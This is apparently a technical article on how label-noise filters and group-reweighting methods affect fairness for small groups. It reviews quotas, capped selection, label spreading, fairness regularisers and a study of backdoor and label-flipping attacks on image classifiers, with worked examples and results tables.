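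A filter's precision in a group, meaning the share of removed examples whose labels were wrong, can be low just because the group's labels are cleaner. Suppose a filter removes 80% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones in each of two groups. If 10% of the labels are wrong in one group and 2% in the other, 64% of the removed examples are wrong in the first and only 25% in the second. The new labels must also be better than the old ones. Annotators who share the original bias will confirm it, so they should at least not see the old labels. For contested labels, the developer needs annotators from each relevant group and should report each group's answers separately.

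A developer can test how a filter affects the finished model's performance on a group by putting the group's removed examples back and retraining. In the worked example, restoring B's 340 examples raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%, while A stays at 100%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran a similar test when they prevented EPIC from removing rare groups. Restoring the examples also brings back their wrong labels, so the test measures the filter's net effect on the group. It can show no difference even when the filter deleted many useful examples, if removing the wrong labels helped as much as losing the useful examples hurt. It can also show no difference because the model fails to learn the group's pattern either way. Results for small groups vary between training runs, by up to 8 points in the Waterbirds experiments, so the developer needs to train several times.

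**Retraining after removing the same number of examples at random** separates the effect of having less data from the effect of losing particular examples. The random removals must match the filter's count in each group. Removing 1,240 examples at random from the whole dataset would take about 124 from B, whereas the filter took 340. In the worked example, removing 340 at random from B leaves its accuracy at about 90%, so the drop to 70% must come from which examples the filter chose. If random removal did as much harm, the problem would be that B has too little data to lose any. This control does not show whether the filter was right to remove those examples. In the second situation, random removal leaves B at 66% and the filter raises it to 100%.

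**Trusted test labels give a better measure of worst-group accuracy.** Errors in test labels tend to obscure the gap between groups. If 10% of the test labels in the worked example are wrong at random, the filtered model appears 90% accurate for A and 66% for B, a gap of 24 points when the true gap is 30. Adebayo and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the test labels while keeping the model fixed, and in every dataset the measured calibration error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest.

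When test labels are biased, measured results can improve while true results get worse. In the third situation, the filter lowers B's true accuracy from 76% to 60%, but accuracy on the recorded labels rises from 81% to 84%. The face experiment by Parikh and colleagues showed the same pattern. When the share of altered outlines for women rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured on the recorded outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

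Trusted labels are expensive, and small groups provide few test examples. With 100 test examples from B, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point fall but not a 2-point one. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. B's 70% is an average of 100% for most of its members and zero for the 300 in the distinct region, and a test that gives only overall accuracy for A and B does not show this difference.

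## What can be done when group membership is known?

If an audit shows that a filter removes a small group's correct examples, a developer who knows each example's group can limit how much the filter removes from that group. This prevents most of the harm but does much less to give the group the benefits of filtering, because the filter is still no better at telling the group's wrong labels from its correct ones.

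### A removal quota for each group

In the worked example, the filter removed 900 examples from group A (10%) and 340 from group B (34%). Suppose the developer makes it remove 10% of each group instead. In A, the 900 examples with the highest loss are the 900 wrong labels, so the filter removes the same examples as before. In B, it can now remove only 100 of the 340 examples that disagree with the model. The simple model gives all 340 the same loss, so assume the filter picks the 100 at random. Of the 340, 270 are correct labels from B's distinct region and 70 are wrong labels from its ordinary part, so the filter removes about 79 correct labels and 21 wrong ones.

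| Part of group B | Correct, kept | Wrong, kept | Accuracy of the final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (700 people) | 630 | 49 | 92.7% |
| Distinct region (300 people) | 191 | 30 | 86.4% |

Accuracy in B is (700 × 92.7% + 300 × 86.4%) ÷ 1,000, or about 91%, compared with 70% under the unrestricted filter. Overall accuracy is (9,000 × 100% + 1,000 × 91%) ÷ 10,000, or about 99%, compared with 97%.

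Without any filter, both groups had 90% accuracy. The quota raises B's accuracy by about 1 point and A's by 10, which leaves a 9-point gap that did not exist before filtering. A different quota would not close the gap, because no quota raises B's accuracy above 91% as long as the filter draws evenly from the 340.

The order of removal matters more. If B's exceptions had slightly higher losses than its wrong labels, all 100 removals would come from the distinct region and B's accuracy would be 88.5%, a little worse than with no filter. If the wrong labels had higher losses, the filter would first remove all 70 wrong labels in the ordinary part, and B's accuracy would be about 97%.

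A quota can also keep wrong labels in the data. In one of the audit examples, 34% of B's labels are wrong at random and the model is right about everyone, so the filter works perfectly without a quota. A 10% quota leaves 240 errors among 900 examples, so only 73% of the labels are correct. A 34% quota would solve this problem, but in the original example it would bring back all of the damage. The developer therefore needs to know each group's noise rate as well as who belongs to the group, and could estimate the rate by relabelling a random sample.

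### Selecting clean examples under caps

Roh and colleagues designed a method that changes the limits during training. After 100 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, it reselects examples in each epoch, weights them, trains on them and adjusts the limits.

The selection step solves this problem:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(d_i)\,p_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\le\tau n,\qquad |S_{(y,z)}|\le\lambda_{(y,z)}\,|S_y|$$

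Here $p_i$ is 1 if the method keeps example $d_i$ and 0 if it drops it, and *τ* is the share of recorded labels that are correct, so the method keeps at most *τn* examples. $S_y$ is the set of selected examples with label *y*, and $S_{(y,z)}$ is the subset of $S_y$ from group *z*. The cap $\lambda_{(y,z)}$ is the largest share of $S_y$ that can come from group *z*. For each label, the groups' caps sum to 1. With two labels and two groups, there are four caps.

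As written, the problem is best solved by selecting nothing, since an empty set has a loss of zero. Roh and colleagues avoid this by giving each example a value, equal to the highest loss in the data minus the example's own loss, and maximising the total value of the selected examples. This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a limit. Here there are five limits, one for the total selected and one for each cap.

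The caps also need loosening. Because they add up to 1, the selection can satisfy them only if every group supplies exactly its share. A procedure that adds one example at a time could not even start, since the first example would make up 100% of its label's selection. When Roh and colleagues convert the problem to a knapsack, the caps become

$$|S_{(y,z)}|\le\lambda_{(y,z)}\,|S_y|+(\tau n-|S|)$$

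where |*S*| is the number of examples selected so far. A group can exceed its share by as many examples as there are free places left, and this leeway shrinks as the places fill up.

Two examples with the same label and group count equally toward every limit, so the best selection always consists of the lowest-loss examples from each combination of label and group. With two labels and two groups, a computer can search for the best four numbers of examples to keep. Roh and colleagues describe the problem as strongly NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can always find the best answer in a reasonable time. Knapsack problems with many limits are strongly NP-hard in general, but it doesn't follow that this one is.

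In any case, they use a simple greedy algorithm:

1. Sort all the examples from lowest loss to highest.
2. Go down the list and add each example if doing so breaks none of the limits.
3. Skip it otherwise.

This algorithm is fast, but low-loss examples from a large group can use up the leeway before it reaches many from a small one. In the worked example, with caps of 90% for A and 10% for B, a total limit of 9,000, equally common labels and random order among equal losses, the algorithm selects about 700 examples from B, compared with 900 under the fixed quota. Only about 32 of the 700 are correctly labeled examples from the distinct region. B's accuracy is then about 84%, compared with 70% under the filter and 91% under the quota.

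The weighting step makes up for such shortfalls. The method multiplies the weight of each selected example by

$$\frac{\lambda_{(y,z)}\,|S_y|}{|S_{(y,z)}|}$$

which is the number of examples the group should have supplied divided by the number it did supply. In the worked example, each of B's 700 examples would count about 1.27 times. This increases B's total influence on the model, but it gives extra weight to B's remaining wrong labels too. It also can't restore a pattern that the filter has deleted completely.

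### Adjusting the caps during training

The caps come from a technique for fair training on data assumed to be clean. Training usually draws small random batches of examples. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, change the mix of groups in the batches so that a group for which the model does badly appears more often. The 2021 method applies the same rule to its caps:

$$\lambda^{(t+1)}_{(y,z)}=\lambda^{(t)}_{(y,z)}-\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\left(L_{(y,z')}-L_{(y,z)}\right)$$

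$L_{(y,z)}$ is the average loss on the selected examples with label *y* from group *z*, *z′* is the other group, and *α* is a small step between 0.0001 and 0.001. If group *z* has the higher loss, the sign is −1 and the group's cap goes up by *α*. With *α* = 0.001, a cap of 10% that rises for 20 epochs in a row reaches 12%.

When there is only one gap to close, such as the gap in recall, FairBatch provably moves its setting steadily towards the value with the smallest gap and then keeps it within one step of that value. For example, with steps of 0.001, the setting takes 40 rounds to move from 0.10 to a best value of 0.14. The proof requires mild conditions on the loss and assumes that training finds the best model for each setting. Equalized odds involves two gaps, so FairBatch adjusts for only the wider one at each step, and the proof doesn't cover this case. The 2021 method has no convergence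 guarantee, although Roh and colleagues had no trouble with convergence in their experiments.

The rule has a weakness on noisy data because it measures loss on the selected examples, using their recorded labels. If the selection already leaves out every example that contradicts the model, the two groups will have similar losses and the caps will barely change. If a group has a high loss because many of its labels are wrong, its cap will rise and more of its mislabeled examples will stay in the training set.

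### What the caps and weights achieved

The table shows results on clean test data after an attacker flipped the 10% of training labels that would do the most damage. The first row is loss trimming alone. The gap is the equalized-odds gap in points.

| Method | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming alone | 71.6% | 42.4 | 53.6% | 14.5 |
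| Trimming with weights, no caps | 71.8% | 7.0 | 52.0% | 11.0 |
| Trimming with caps, no weights | 72.7% | 23.3 | 53.1% | 15.2 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 6.4 | 52.1% | 4.4 |

On the synthetic data, the full method cut the gap by 36 points and raised accuracy slightly. Most of the reduction came from the weights. Adding the caps took the gap from 7.0 to 6.4, a change about as large as the variation between runs. This makes sense because the caps have little to protect when neither synthetic group has a pattern of its own.

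On COMPAS, neither part of the method closed much of the gap alone, but together they cut it to 4.4 points. That smaller gap is hard to interpret because the full method's accuracy was slightly below the roughly 53% that comes from predicting that nobody will reoffend. The single-group attack provides better evidence. Under that attack, the full method had a gap of 8.4 points, compared with 57.3 for trimming, and its accuracy was 54.5%. On AdultCensus, under the unrestricted attack, its gap was 2.9 points, compared with 8.7 for trimming. Its accuracy was 77.1%, about 2 points higher than predicting the lower income for everyone.

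Trimming first and rebalancing afterwards usually worked less well than doing both together. When Roh and colleagues trimmed the synthetic data and then ran FairBatch on what was left, the gap was 19.9 points. When they trimmed with weights but no caps, it was 7.0. That version also trims without regard to group and rebalances, but the main difference is that it ranks the examples again as the rebalanced model changes. This repetition probably matters more than the caps do on these data. On COMPAS under the single-group attack, the two-step version had a gap of 31.5 points. The exception was AdultCensus under the same attack, where the two-step version matched the full method at 4.7 points. There, trimming followed by a penalty on the link between gender and prediction gave a smaller demographic-parity gap (1.3 points compared with 3.4).

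Developers who do use separate steps for cleaning and fairness should put the fairness step last. In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019) took census income data to which they had added planted examples and duplicates. They removed outliers, merged duplicates, and reweighted examples so that men and women had equal rates of positive labels. They measured fairness as the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions, where 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.68 when reweighting came last, 0.38 when it came first, and 0.40 when they reweighted without any cleaning. Accuracy was around 78% whether reweighting came first or last.

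In a small example from that paper, one of three men and two of three women have a high-income label. Giving the high-income man a weight of 4 raises the men's rate to 67%, which matches the women's. If the other two men's records turn out to describe the same person and the developer merges them, the weight should be 2. Leaving it at 4 gives the men a rate of 80%.

Rebalancing groups without cleaning the labels can lower accuracy even as it narrows the gap between groups. On the synthetic data under the single-group attack, FairBatch alone cut the demographic-parity gap from 30.0 to 8.2 points but lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 52.6%.

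### Using trusted data or a pretrained model

An earlier method from the same researchers, *FR-Train* (2020), relies on a small set of clean examples. It trains a classifier alongside two other networks, called discriminators. One learns to infer a person's group from the classifier's prediction, and the other learns to distinguish the training examples, labelled with the classifier's predictions, from the clean examples. Training pushes the classifier towards predictions that make both discriminators fail, so that the predictions reveal little about group and resemble clean labels.

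On COMPAS, FR-Train reached 62.0% accuracy with an equalized-odds gap of 7.4 points, using a clean set about a tenth the size of the training set, or roughly 380 people. When Roh and colleagues replaced the clean set with one with the same share of flipped labels as the training data, accuracy fell to 50.2%. Cleaning that set with loss trimming raised accuracy only to 53.1%, close to the 52.1% of the method with caps. So FR-Train's 10-point advantage over that method came from the trusted labels. The experiment doesn't include a model trained on those 380 people alone, so it is unclear how much the discriminators added.

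A pretrained model can sometimes be used in place of clean data. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on RHO-LOSS, a method that prefers examples that the current model fits badly but a reference model trained on clean data fits well. Such examples probably have correct labels that the current model has not yet learned. In the worked example, a reference model that had learned B's exception would fit the 270 correct labels in the distinct region and not the wrong ones, so this rule would keep the correctly labeled examples that loss trimming deletes.

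One method replaces the reference model with CLIP, which was pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP has its own biases, so the method adds a correction that compares CLIP's predictions with labels drawn from the other group. At each step, it takes 320 examples and trains on the best 32. The test task was to predict whether people in CelebA portraits wear heavy makeup, with gender as the group.

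| Wrong labels | Method | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Random selection | 82.0% | 29 |
| 20% | RHO-LOSS | 80.5% | 22 |
| 20% | New method | 86.5% | 21 |
| 40% | Random selection | 81.0% | 31 |
| 40% | RHO-LOSS | 79.7% | 28 |
| 40% | New method | 85.2% | 20 |

CLIP's own predictions were only 62% accurate, with a gap of about 60 points, so the method can use a reference model that would be unacceptable as a classifier. But with 20% of labels wrong, the recall gap was still 38 points, compared with 52 for random selection, and both figures varied a lot between runs. The paper's final formula also adds CLIP's loss where the derivation subtracts it, which would favour the labels that CLIP's predictions contradict. The reported results fit the derivation better, since the method selected fewer examples with biased labels than random selection or RHO-LOSS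 did. The paper presents the method as suitable for any kind of data, but tests it only on photographs of faces. A lender may have no pretrained model that can make useful predictions about its applicants.

### Quotas based on class error

A developer can also set each class's quota according to how badly the model does on that class. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, do this for data pruning, which discards training examples to save computing power. They found that average accuracy can hide serious damage from existing pruning methods. One of the best methods by that measure deleted entire classes when it reduced CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, to a tenth of its size.

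DRoP first trains a model on all the data and measures each class's error rate (one minus recall) on separate validation examples. It then keeps a fraction of each class proportional to that error rate. Suppose two classes have 500 examples each, with error rates of 10% and 30%, and the developer wants to keep half of the data. DRoP keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If the developer wants to keep 80%, the harder class's proportional share would be 120%, so DRoP keeps all of that class and 60% of the easier one to reach the total.

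DRoP deletes examples at random within each class. The justification is a simple model in which each class follows a bell curve and one curve is twice as wide as the other. With equal numbers of training examples, the best dividing line between the classes gives error rates of 4.8% for the narrow class and 12.1% for the wide one. Randomly deleting half of the narrow class moves the line so that both error rates are 9.1%, and the average error rises by less than a point. Deleting the easiest examples first also removes more of the narrow class than of the wide one, but it leaves the line almost where it was.

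When Vysogorets and colleagues used their pruning method, DRoP, to remove half of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by almost 6 points. Training on all the data with extra weight on the classes with high error raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. DRoP also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it did about as well as more elaborate methods that use the full dataset.

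DRoP deletes examples at random within each class, so on average it leaves each class's rate of wrong labels unchanged. Its main experiments add no wrong labels. If the validation labels are noisy too, a class with many wrong labels will appear to have a high error rate, and DRoP will keep more of its examples. The idea is still useful for label cleaning, because a high error rate in a class is a sign that a loss-based filter will remove too many of that class's correct examples.

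### Correcting labels and changing the loss

The label-correction method *GFLC* compares each group's share of positive labels with the overall share. If a group's share differs from the overall share by more than 5% of that overall share, the method flips enough labels to bring it within that range. It selects the labels using a score that weights disagreement with the labels of similar examples at 0.6, the uncertainty of a model's prediction at 0.2, and the improvement in demographic parity at 0.2.

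The researchers tested GFLC on a dataset of a million bank account applications, 1.15% of them fraudulent, after flipping labels only among applicants aged 50 and over. They compared it with Fair-OBNC, an earlier method that also takes demographic parity into account when correcting labels.

| Wrong labels among applicants aged 50 and over | GFLC: AUC | Fair-OBNC: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
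| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

The comparison gives GFLC an advantage, because the Fair-OBNC figures are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings. It also doesn't include a model trained on the uncorrected labels, so it doesn't show that either method helped.

The test is also unusually easy. With a noise rate of 5%, about 6% of the older applicants have a fraud label, and 82% of those labels are wrong because true fraud is rare. Flipping fraud labels at random in this group would be right about four times out of five. Shuffling the age column beforehand also gave both groups the same true fraud rate, so equalising the recorded rates is the right goal. If the true rates differed, the same rule would flip correct labels.

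Another option is to keep all the labels and add a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises an unwanted property of the model. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on heart disease and unequal label errors was discussed earlier, penalise any link between group and true label among people with the same score. Without such a link, a risk score of 30% corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. The true labels are unknown, so the method estimates the link from the recorded labels and each group's noise rates.

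They added two versions of the term to seven standard losses, most of them noise-resistant. On the AdultCensus income data, with cross-entropy as the loss, the better version cut the average difference between groups in true rates at the same score from 2.9 points to 1.6, and AUC stayed at 0.90. On data about whether law students pass the bar exam, the smallest gap (5.0 points) came from a model with an AUC of 0.26. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so this model usually ranked students who failed above those who passed, which makes its small gap worthless.

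The researchers obtained these results in favourable conditions, since they knew the exact noise rates and used clean validation labels to choose among models. When they estimated the noise rates from the data, the term still usually narrowed the gap but helped overall performance less. They note that estimating such rates generally requires extra information or assumptions. The method also assumes that errors are random among people with the same group and true label, which may not hold for arrest records or missed diagnoses.

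### What a developer has to know

Each of these methods needs information that developers often lack. Roh and colleagues gave their method the share of correct labels as an input, although they suggest that developers could estimate it by cross-validation. One figure for the whole dataset isn't enough when the noise rate differs between groups, as the example with 34% wrong labels in group B showed.

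The evidence also comes from small or artificial tests. Roh and colleagues tested the capped method only on a simple model, using at most about 31,000 training records and deliberately harmful label errors.

Most of the experiments compare two groups on one attribute. Two labels, two sexes and five ethnic groups would require 20 caps, some of them for very few people. With more than two groups, FairBatch reduces computation by comparing only neighbouring groups in a list. Each of five groups might then be within 2 points of the next, while the first and last are 8 points apart. Caps also don't protect a part of a group that nobody has labelled. A cap for B limits total removals from B, but all of them can still come from its distinct region.

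Small errors in the group labels may do little harm. Suppose 10% of the people in each group in the worked example are randomly recorded in the wrong group. With a 10% quota for each recorded group, the filter removes about 172 examples from the real group B, up from 100. B's accuracy is still about 91%, because the harm from removing more correct exceptions roughly cancels out the benefit of removing more wrong labels. A's accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%. Errors that follow a pattern could do more damage. For example, if the records put most people from B's distinct region in A, the quota for B would not protect them.

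Having no group labels is a harder problem, and laws often restrict who may collect them. In the US, for example, lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. These methods need group labels only for the data used to build the model, so a developer could ask volunteers for them or buy a labelled sample. But people who agree to answer may differ from those who don't, and data collected years ago may have no group labels.

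## What can be done when group membership is unknown?

Without group labels, a developer can't set a quota for each group. Developers usually guess which examples come from small groups by looking at which ones a model gets wrong, then give those examples more weight instead of deleting them. This raises worst-group accuracy a lot when the training labels are right, but when some are wrong, it also gives the mislabeled examples more weight.

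### Finding small groups by their difficulty

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, has three steps:

1. Train a model under tight limits, so that it learns the common patterns and little else.
2. List the training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times.

GEORGE, a 2020 method, finds small groups by training an ordinary model and clustering the examples in each class by how similar their internal representations are. It then treats each cluster as a group and trains a new model to lower the loss of whichever group is doing worst, which in practice gives extra weight to small clusters.

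Both methods work as intended on clean data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on the CelebA portraits, where blond men are the small group. With only 0.05% of the training data tampered with, worst-group accuracy was 82%, compared with 43% for ordinary training.

In the worked example, a first model that learns only group A's rule misclassifies exactly the 1,240 examples that the filter removed, and these make up the list in step 2. Of the 1,240, 970 have wrong labels and 270 are correct examples from B's distinct region. Just Train Twice therefore repeats the wrong labels along with the correct examples.

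Repeating the listed examples a few times helps. If each one counts five times, learning B's exception raises a model's weighted agreement with the labels by 8.8 points instead of 2.4, so the second model is much more likely to learn it. But A's 900 wrong labels then count as 4,500, against 8,100 correct ones. At a factor of nine, the wrong and correct labels in A have equal weight. At 50, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones by 45,000 to 8,100, and a model that follows the heavier label in each part of the data gets everyone in A wrong.

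In general, wrong labels outweigh correct ones once the repetition factor exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the noise rate. This threshold is 9 at 10% noise and 99 at 1%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, using settings close to the original ones, repeated the listed examples 100 times on Waterbirds and 50 times on CelebA. Real networks don't follow the weights this exactly, but with factors that large, training can tolerate very little label noise.

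### Tampered examples in the boosted set

The 2024 experiments measured what share of each kind of data the two methods marked as belonging to a small group. In all five experiments, the methods marked a larger share of the tampered examples (98.2% to 100%) than of the rarest real group (93.4% to 96.7%). They marked only 5% to 12.5% of the common groups' examples.

Those percentages understate how mixed the boosted set is, because the common groups are so large. On CelebA, the set would contain roughly 15,700 portraits from common groups, 1,600 tampered ones and 1,400 of blond men. Having GEORGE set the number of clusters automatically didn't help either, since it still put most of the tampered images and the rarest group together in one small cluster.

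Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then compared each method as designed with a version in which they kept every tampered example out of the boosted set.

| Method, data and attack | Attack success, as designed | Attack success, tampered examples kept out | Worst-group accuracy, as designed | Worst-group accuracy, tampered examples kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
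| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 15.8% | 0.4% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, flipped labels | 31.4% | 0.8% | 61.6% | 82.3% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, altered pictures | 20.0% | 13.3% | 76.1% | 75.9% |

The backdoor succeeds when the attacker's mark makes the model misclassify a test image it would otherwise get right. For flipped labels, success is measured as the targeted group's relative loss of accuracy. The last row is weak evidence because it rests on five target images in each of three runs, so the difference between 20.0% and 13.3% is a single image out of fifteen. With 100 targets, the figures were 8.6% and 5.6%.

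The CelebA row is the most worrying for a developer because neither worst-group accuracy, which the method is meant to improve, nor overall accuracy would have revealed the problem. Worst-group accuracy was the same whether the attack succeeded almost every time or almost never, and overall accuracy differed by one point.

Flipped labels do show up in worst-group accuracy, but only once there are enough of them. A separate set of runs on CelebA included ordinary training as a baseline:

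| Share of training data tampered with | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice | Targeted group's loss, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43.3% | 82.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 41.1% | 83.3% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 45.0% | 77.9% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 46.8% |

With ordinary training, the targeted group never lost more than 0.3%. So at 2%, Just Train Twice had lost nearly all of its benefit and had also made the attack work. This fits the arithmetic above, where a factor of 50 makes wrong labels outweigh correct ones once they exceed about 2% of a group.

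Lowering the factor from 100 to 20 on Waterbirds raised the backdoor attack's success rate from 20% to 67% and cut worst-group accuracy from 78% to 72%. The paper doesn't explain this, and the results at several settings varied a lot between runs.

Several newer methods find small groups by other signs of difficulty, such as disagreement within an ensemble of models, or between a model stopped early and one trained to the end. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these methods to have the same flaw because measures of difficulty tend to be correlated, but they did not run the methods to check.

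### Combining a defence with boosting

A method that boosts too much and one that removes too much might correct each other. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack. They used EPIC, the filter for isolated examples, to list suspicious examples, and kept those out of the set that Just Train Twice boosts. EPIC's list grows during training, so they tried stopping EPIC at three different points.

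| When EPIC stops | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% | 86.7% |
| After 3 epochs | 76.5% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
| After 5 epochs | 73.4% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| After 7 epochs | 42.3% | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| Perfect list of suspects | 81.4% | 0.5% | 91.0% |

Reducing the attack's success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points, because by then EPIC's list included most of the rare group. The middle setting cut the attack's success rate by two thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by less than five points. However, worst-group accuracy at that setting varied by 7.4 points between runs, and a developer would have no obvious way to find it without knowing which examples were tampered with. Overall accuracy was highest at the setting that was worst for the rare group.

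### Why a noise-robust loss is not enough

Accidental errors are far more common than attacks, and many loss functions resist them. But training the first model with one of those losses, to keep wrong labels from affecting it, makes the list worse.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples come from a small group that the first model gets wrong, and the model is right about everyone else. If all the labels are correct, the list of examples where the model's prediction differs from the label contains exactly those 100. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the list contains 990 mislabelled examples from the large group and 90 correctly labelled examples from the small group, so 92% of it is label errors. If the first model had learned every true pattern, including the small group's, the list would contain only mislabelled examples.

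Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, tested this with RAD, a method that retrains only the last layer of a finished network, which turns the internal representation into a prediction. RAD finds the errors made by a tightly restricted last layer, then fits a new one that gives those errors more weight. When RAD used a noise-robust loss to find the errors, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% at 10% noise, 58.1% at 15% and 46.5% at 20%. On a set of coloured digits with 20% noise, worst-group accuracy fell to 47.2% with the noise-robust loss but was 89.5% with RAD's usual loss.

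### Repairing the labels before boosting

Stromberg and colleagues propose correcting the labels first. For each example, they find its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation and replace its label with the majority label among them. One round of this was enough in practice. They then run RAD, or a related method called SELF, on the corrected labels. SELF is especially sensitive to label noise because it fine-tunes the last layer only on the network's highest-loss errors.

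The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over ten random draws of the noise. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions a minority identity. END is an earlier method that picks examples by how uncertain the model is about them.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% → 30% noise | CelebA, 0% → 30% noise | CivilComments, 0% → 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
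| RAD | 91.2 → 19.5 | 83.9 → 0 | 81.0 → 54.4 |
| RAD after label spreading | 90.9 → 86.9 | 83.9 → 79.5 | 81.0 → 78.6 |
| SELF | 92.8 → 0.7 | 83.5 → 60.7 | 60.6 → 60.0 |
| SELF after label spreading | 92.7 → 82.4 | 83.5 → 74.0 | 60.7 → 61.3 |
| END | 82.8 → 81.8 | 82.6 → 77.8 | not tested |
| Reweighting with true group labels | 91.6 → 84.8 | 86.7 → 82.1 | 80.3 → 79.4 |

At 10% noise on Waterbirds, SELF's accuracy had already fallen to 7.6%. That is far below chance, which means the last layer had learned the wrong labels, as expected from the arithmetic on repetition. With label spreading, RAD performed about as well as a method that was given every training example's group. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, RAD did slightly better because the other method trained on uncorrected labels.

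These are the best results of any method here that works without group labels in training, but the test conditions were favorable. The network that produced the internal representation was trained on clean labels. Stromberg and colleagues argue that this matters little, because other researchers have found that such representations are fairly robust to noise, but they did not test this themselves. The noise was random and equally likely in both directions. The retraining data for Waterbirds came from a split in which the background does not predict the type of bird, so the rare group was less rare than in the original training set.

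A larger number of neighbours, *k*, corrects noise better but can mislabel small groups. If 30% of labels are wrong at random and all of an example's neighbours share its true label, a vote of 11 neighbours is wrong about 8% of the time and a vote of 31 about 1%. More noise therefore requires a larger *k*, as Stromberg and colleagues also found in their tests. But suppose a cluster of 15 correctly labelled examples is surrounded by examples with the other label. With *k* = 31, each of the 15 gets at most 15 votes from its own cluster (counting itself) and 16 from outside, so the method flips all of their labels. With *k* = 11, this happens only to clusters of five or fewer.

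In the worked example, B's distinct region has 300 members, and label spreading would correct nearly every error without changing the 270 correct labels. RAD's list would then contain almost nothing but B's exceptions. So the method protects a small group that is compact and has a few dozen members, but it can harm a tiny group more than a filter would, because flipping a correct label trains the model on a wrong one. The coloured digits, where each class forms several separate clusters, already needed a smaller *k* than the photographs did.

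### Penalising gaps between clusters

A developer can avoid both deleting and boosting by keeping every example and penalising the model for uneven performance. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data*, add a term to the loss:

$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\sum_{i}\left|\,\bar p_i-\bar p\,\right|$$

Here $\bar p_i$ is the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels in subpopulation *i*, $\bar p$ is the same average over all the data, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The subpopulations come from a pretrained image model, which sorts the pictures into either as many clusters as there are classes or two parts, one large and one small.

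In the worked example, with agreement in place of probability, a model that follows A's rule agrees with 90% of A's labels, 66% of B's and 87.6% overall. The group figures are 2.4 and 21.6 points from the average, which makes a penalty of 24 points when *λ* is 1. Learning B's exception would remove the penalty, so the reward for learning it rises from 2.4 points to 26.4, provided that the clusters happen to match A and B.

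The penalty has the same problem as the other methods. If the model is right about everyone in B and 34% of B's labels are wrong at random, the penalty is also 24 points. The model can reduce it only by memorising B's wrong labels or fitting A worse.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR photographs with unbalanced classes and wrong labels. With half the labels wrong at random and the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, the penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.4% to 46.3%. With 20% noise and milder imbalance, the gain was about one point. They also combined the penalty with several noise-resistant losses. At a lenient 10% significance threshold, the two-part split gave a significant improvement in 11 of 12 combinations of loss and dataset, and the finer clusters in only 4. They attribute the finer clusters' weaker results to small training batches, which held an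 average of 1.28 examples from each of 100 clusters, too few for a stable estimate of the gap.

On photographs with real human labelling errors, the penalty helped in 31 of 36 comparisons, with gains over ordinary training of at most 3.7 points. A later version of the paper, *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer* by Wei, Zhu and colleagues, also has results for Clothing1M, a large set of clothing pictures with real errors, where the gains at the default strength were at most 0.3 points. All these figures are averages over classes and use the best accuracy reached during training, which makes every method look better. Plots of single classes show that the weakest ones tended to gain, but the paper does not report worst-class accuracy.

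The same work casts doubt on earlier advice, based on Liu's theory, to prefer label smoothing over peer loss for rare cases. On unbalanced CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, Wei and colleagues found that label smoothing had almost zero accuracy on the classes that ordinary training handled badly, while peer loss mostly hurt the classes that were already doing well.

### Learning the weights during training

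LiLAW, a 2025 method from Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, gives each example a weight that depends on two numbers. One is *s*, the probability that the model gives the recorded label, and the other is *m*, the highest probability it gives to any label. The example's loss is multiplied by

$$w=\sigma(\alpha s-m)+\sigma(m-\beta s)+e^{-(\delta s-m)^2/2}$$

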